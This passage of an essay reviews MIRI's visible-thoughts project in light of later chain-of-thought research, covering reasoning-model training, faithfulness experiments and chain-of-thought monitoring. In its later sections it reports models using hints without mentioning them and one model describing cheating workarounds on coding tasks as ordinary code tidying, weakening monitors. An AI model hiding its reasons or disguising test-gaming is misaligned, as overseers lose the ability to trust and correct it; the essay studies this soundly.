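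MIRI also did not explain why production had fallen short. Low pay, long runs, a demanding standard and slow reviewing could each have held it back. Working out which of these mattered would require figures such as how many people applied, passed the trial and finished a run.

MIRI said in 2021 that it planned to report prize awards publicly, but the only public amount found is the $5,320 awarded to Vanilla_cabs's team. Web searches found no released dataset and no figure for the number of finished runs or the total MIRI paid. It is therefore unclear whether MIRI had collected 50 good runs by May 2024 and gave up on a half-complete dataset large enough for a first experiment, or had only five and never got past the trial stage.

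## What later reasoning models show about the hypothesis

When MIRI closed the project in May 2024, saying that machine learning had moved on, language models were already writing out their reasoning, and getting them to do so had not required annotated stories. The practice began in AI Dungeon, more than a year before MIRI announced its bounty.

### Doing sums in a fantasy game

GPT-3 usually failed at multiplication and other simple arithmetic when people just asked for the answer. In July 2020 some AI Dungeon players found that it often got the right answer if they made up a conversation with a character and had the character work through the problem one step at a time. The writer Gwern Branwen tells this history in *NN Inner Monologue* and collected early examples in the *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*. In one example, users of the message board 4chan talked to Holo, a wise wolf from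 a series of Japanese novels. Another early user had GPT-3 add an "internal monologue" in parentheses, the punctuation MIRI later chose for Doylist thoughts.

One LessWrong user went a bit further and got GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers. The user first had it propose the steps, then ran one copy to pick out the first number and another to keep the running total. GPT-3 still made mistakes with large sums.

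Branwen explains the effect by noting that a model that gets each step of a problem right with probability p gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. Over five steps, raising the reliability of each step from 90% to 99% raises the chance of a correct answer from 59% to 95%. Writing the steps down makes each one easier, and the gains compound. Branwen also speculates that the text served as GPT-3's working memory, because the model had no other place to keep an intermediate result. People rarely show their work in ordinary writing, so GPT-3 didn't either unless someone steered it to.

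Academic researchers soon arrived at the same idea. Maxwell Nye and colleagues published *Show Your Work* (2021) within days of MIRI's announcement. They trained models to write intermediate steps on a "scratchpad" before giving the result of a long addition or predicting what a short computer program would do. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues got models to write such steps without this training by putting eight worked examples before each question. This raised the share of OpenAI's math word problems that Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM solved from 18% to 57%. Later that year, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues showed that models could do this without examples. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised a GPT-3 model's score on an easier set of problems from 18% to 79%.

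Eight worked examples total fewer than a thousand words, while MIRI had planned on 30 million. Eight were enough because the model had already been trained on a great deal of worked-out reasoning from the web, and the examples only showed it which kind of text to continue. Eight examples might not have produced a good dungeon master, since remembering on step 900 that the forest has centaurs in it is a different problem from laying out a sum. But MIRI would have learned something from a cheap trial with a prompt before it paid for the first run.

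MIRI correctly guessed that the model would need to be about as strong as GPT-3. Wei and colleagues found that chains of thought helped only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more.

### Rewarding the answer instead of the thoughts

A prompted model still writes the sort of reasoning that people write. Reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, learn largely by reinforcement learning. A program scores the model's attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. OpenAI did not publish its method in detail, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

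DeepSeek started with a large language model and gave it problems whose answers a computer could check, mostly in mathematics and programming. For each problem the model produced a group of attempts, each with a stretch of reasoning followed by an answer. Attempt i got a reward rᵢ, mainly for a correct answer, and DeepSeek then compared it with the others in the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

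Training raises the probability of all the text in an attempt when Aᵢ is positive and lowers it when Aᵢ is negative. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so Aᵢ is about 1.7 for each correct attempt and about −0.6 for each wrong one. The model shifts strongly toward whatever it wrote in the four correct attempts.

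MIRI's loss L₁ would have rewarded a model for reproducing the thought that a human DM had written. DeepSeek's formula contains no human-written thoughts and rewards the model for correct answers, whatever reasoning comes before them. This favors reasoning that helps the model answer correctly, which imitation alone does not, but it doesn't favor reasoning that people can follow.

During training, DeepSeek's first version, R1-Zero, went from solving about 16% of the problems on a 2024 American mathematics competition to solving more than 70%. Its reasoning grew longer, and it began rechecking its own steps, but the reasoning also mixed languages and was often hard to read. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, some of them R1-Zero's own output cleaned up by human annotators, and added a reward for sticking to one language.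 That reward slightly lowered the model's scores. Human-edited thoughts therefore played a small part in the best-known open reasoning model by making its reasoning readable, though most of its ability came from elsewhere.

Three years after the announcement, a LessWrong reader revisited Soares's guess that training on annotated stories might improve capabilities and wrote, "Good call!" The reader cited o1-preview and DeepSeek's model as language models with visible thoughts, but doubted that training on texts like MIRI's had produced them. Both remarks seem fair. Soares was right that capabilities could improve, but he described improvements in plot, tension and consistency, and the large ones came in mathematics and code. The "relatively modest" gains that MIRI expected may have been a fair estimate for a set of fantasy stories, but not for what models would gain from reasoning before they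 answer.

### The experiments closest to MIRI's

Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune came closest to the original design in *Thought Cloning* (2023). They trained an agent in a simple grid world to follow instructions such as fetching an object from behind a locked door. One part of the agent generated a thought in English, and a second part used the thought, the instruction and what the agent could see to choose the next move. The training loss was the sum of a loss for the thought and a loss for the move, much like MIRI's L₁ and L₂.

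Hu and Clune did not have to pay writers, because a program that could already solve the tasks supplied the demonstrations, and fixed rules turned its internal goals into English. The agent learned faster than one trained on the moves alone and did better on unfamiliar tasks. Hu and Clune also tried a safety use that MIRI would have recognized. They declared certain actions unsafe, such as touching anything red, and stopped the agent whenever its thoughts included a plan to take one. This removed nearly all the unsafe behavior without retraining.

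It was an easy case, though, because the thoughts came from the same goals that produced the moves in the demonstrations, so they were bound to be informative about the next move. A human DM's notes are much less informative about the next line of a story.

An experiment from Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University casts some doubt on the favorable result. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that the group replaced correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant reasoning, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. A model trained only on correct reasoning sometimes wrote invalid steps and still reached the correct solution. MIRI's critics had raised a similar concern in 2021 when they spoke of unrelated mechanisms. A model trained on 30 million words of careful thoughts could have learned that some text belongs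 where the thoughts go, but little about what that text is for.

For fiction, reinforcement learning has an obvious difficulty, which is that no program can check whether a chapter is correct. Alexander Gurung and Mirella Lapata found a substitute in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (2025). Their model read condensed notes on a novel so far and reasoned its way to a plan for the next chapter. A second model, which did not change during training, then measured how much easier the plan made it to predict the chapter that the novelist had really written. In the notation of MIRI's losses, the reward rises with

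log P(s | h, t) − log P(s | h)

where h is now the notes on the story, t the reasoning and plan, and s the novelist's chapter. A plan that makes no difference to the prediction earns nothing. An ideal predictor would gain nothing from any plan, since the first model made it up from the same notes, so the reward can only come from work that the second model failed to do by itself. That is a stricter demand than MIRI's training would have made.

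Human judges preferred the resulting chapters on almost every measure to those from an untrained model and a conventionally fine-tuned one, most clearly in science fiction and fantasy. This is the best evidence so far for Soares's guess about stories, and Gurung and Lapata got it from ordinary novels without annotated thoughts. But they evaluated the chapters and did not test whether a reader could use the model's reasoning to predict a chapter, or edit that reasoning to get a different one, which is what MIRI wanted to know.

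### Editing the thoughts

Most tests of that kind use questions with a right answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic had a model reason through multiple-choice questions. They then cut the reasoning off partway, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. If the answer stayed the same, the model had probably not relied on the part they removed or changed.

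The results depended on the task. On a set of algebra problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of mostly school-level science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time, so the answer was in effect fixed before the model wrote any reasoning. On most tasks, larger models relied on their reasoning less than smaller ones did. One would expect this if models use written steps only when a task requires them, which is discouraging for the use of written reasoning in tasks that models already did well, like fiction.

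In 2025, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that 30% to 60% of the steps that open reasoning models wrote on math questions had minimal effect on the answer, according to Quanta Magazine. They could remove half of the steps with little loss. In a 2024 experiment at New York University, strings of dots worked in place of readable reasoning, since extra tokens let a model do more computation regardless of their content.

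These figures don't show that the remaining steps do nothing. A step with little effect on the answer can still be real reasoning, just as a person who checks a sum twice could skip the second check and usually get the same total. The planted mistakes are similarly hard to interpret, because a model that notices and corrects a mistake will also keep its answer. Many of the newer results also come from smaller open models, and several researchers told the magazine that such findings may not hold for the latest commercial ones.

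A story would be a cleaner test in one respect, because after an edit like the one that turns Morven into an Ice mage, the model has no correct answer to go back to. Nobody seems to have run this test at the scale MIRI had in mind.

### Finding out what drove the output

MIRI also hoped the thoughts would let observers explain why something happened. Anthropic tested a version of this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Yanda Chen and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer to the suggested one, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

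In the remaining cases, a reader would have found a plausible argument for the answer but no sign of what caused the answer. Editing the thoughts would not have revealed the problem, just as it would not reveal a plot twist that a model had already chosen.

Many safety researchers nevertheless think the reasoning is worth reading. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper endorsed by Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, among others, gives two reasons to expect it to be informative. A model may have to write out its reasoning because a task is too hard to do otherwise, or it may tend to write it out even when it doesn't have to. The first reason is more dependable, because a model that needs written reasoning as working memory for a long and complicated plan has to write down at least some of the plan. Claude, by contrast, could use a professor's hint without writing anything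 about it.

Training pressure on a model's chain of thought can make it less informative, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to avoid training chains of thought to "look nice" if they can.

Developers now measure how much a reader can learn about a model's behavior from its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* treats monitorability as a property of both the model and the monitor, so a score can rise because the model writes more clearly or because the monitor is more capable. The monitor is usually another language model, so the scores are weak evidence of what MIRI's "untrained observer" would understand. But the tests include the comparison that MIRI's plan lacked, between a monitor that sees only the chain of thought, one that sees only the model's actions and final output, and one that sees everything. OpenAI scores each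 monitor by multiplying the share of cases with the target behavior that it catches by the share of cases without it that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero because it clears nothing.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports the latest results. Monitors that could read a model's reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions, and they generally did better when the reasoning was longer. This supports the first half of MIRI's hypothesis, that visible thoughts can make a model more understandable.

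The same tests showed the advantage shrinking. Astra's reasoning was less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths. OpenAI attributed this mostly to Astra writing less, with more chains of thought that were empty or nearly empty. Much of the gap closed when both models wrote at length, but it did not close on a set of health questions built around a patient's opinion. On those questions, the added information shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave grounds that seemed independent of that information. Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did, so they could sometimes be more informative than its reasoning.

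On coding tasks that a model could complete only by cheating, Sol tended to write plainly in its reasoning that it was getting around a restriction, while Astra often described the same workaround as ordinary tidying of the code. OpenAI did not take this as proof of deliberate concealment, but such descriptions make the reasoning harder to use.

One likely cause is that newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. In 2026 Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimated that leading models could complete tasks that take a person about three minutes without writing any reasoning, and found that this time was growing exponentially. The UK's AI Security Institute then measured 3.6 minutes for Sol on math problems and 30.9 minutes for Astra. Fortune (2026) also reported that Astra passes information repeatedly through part of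 its network, which leaves some of its reasoning out of the text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has conceded that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing", as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.
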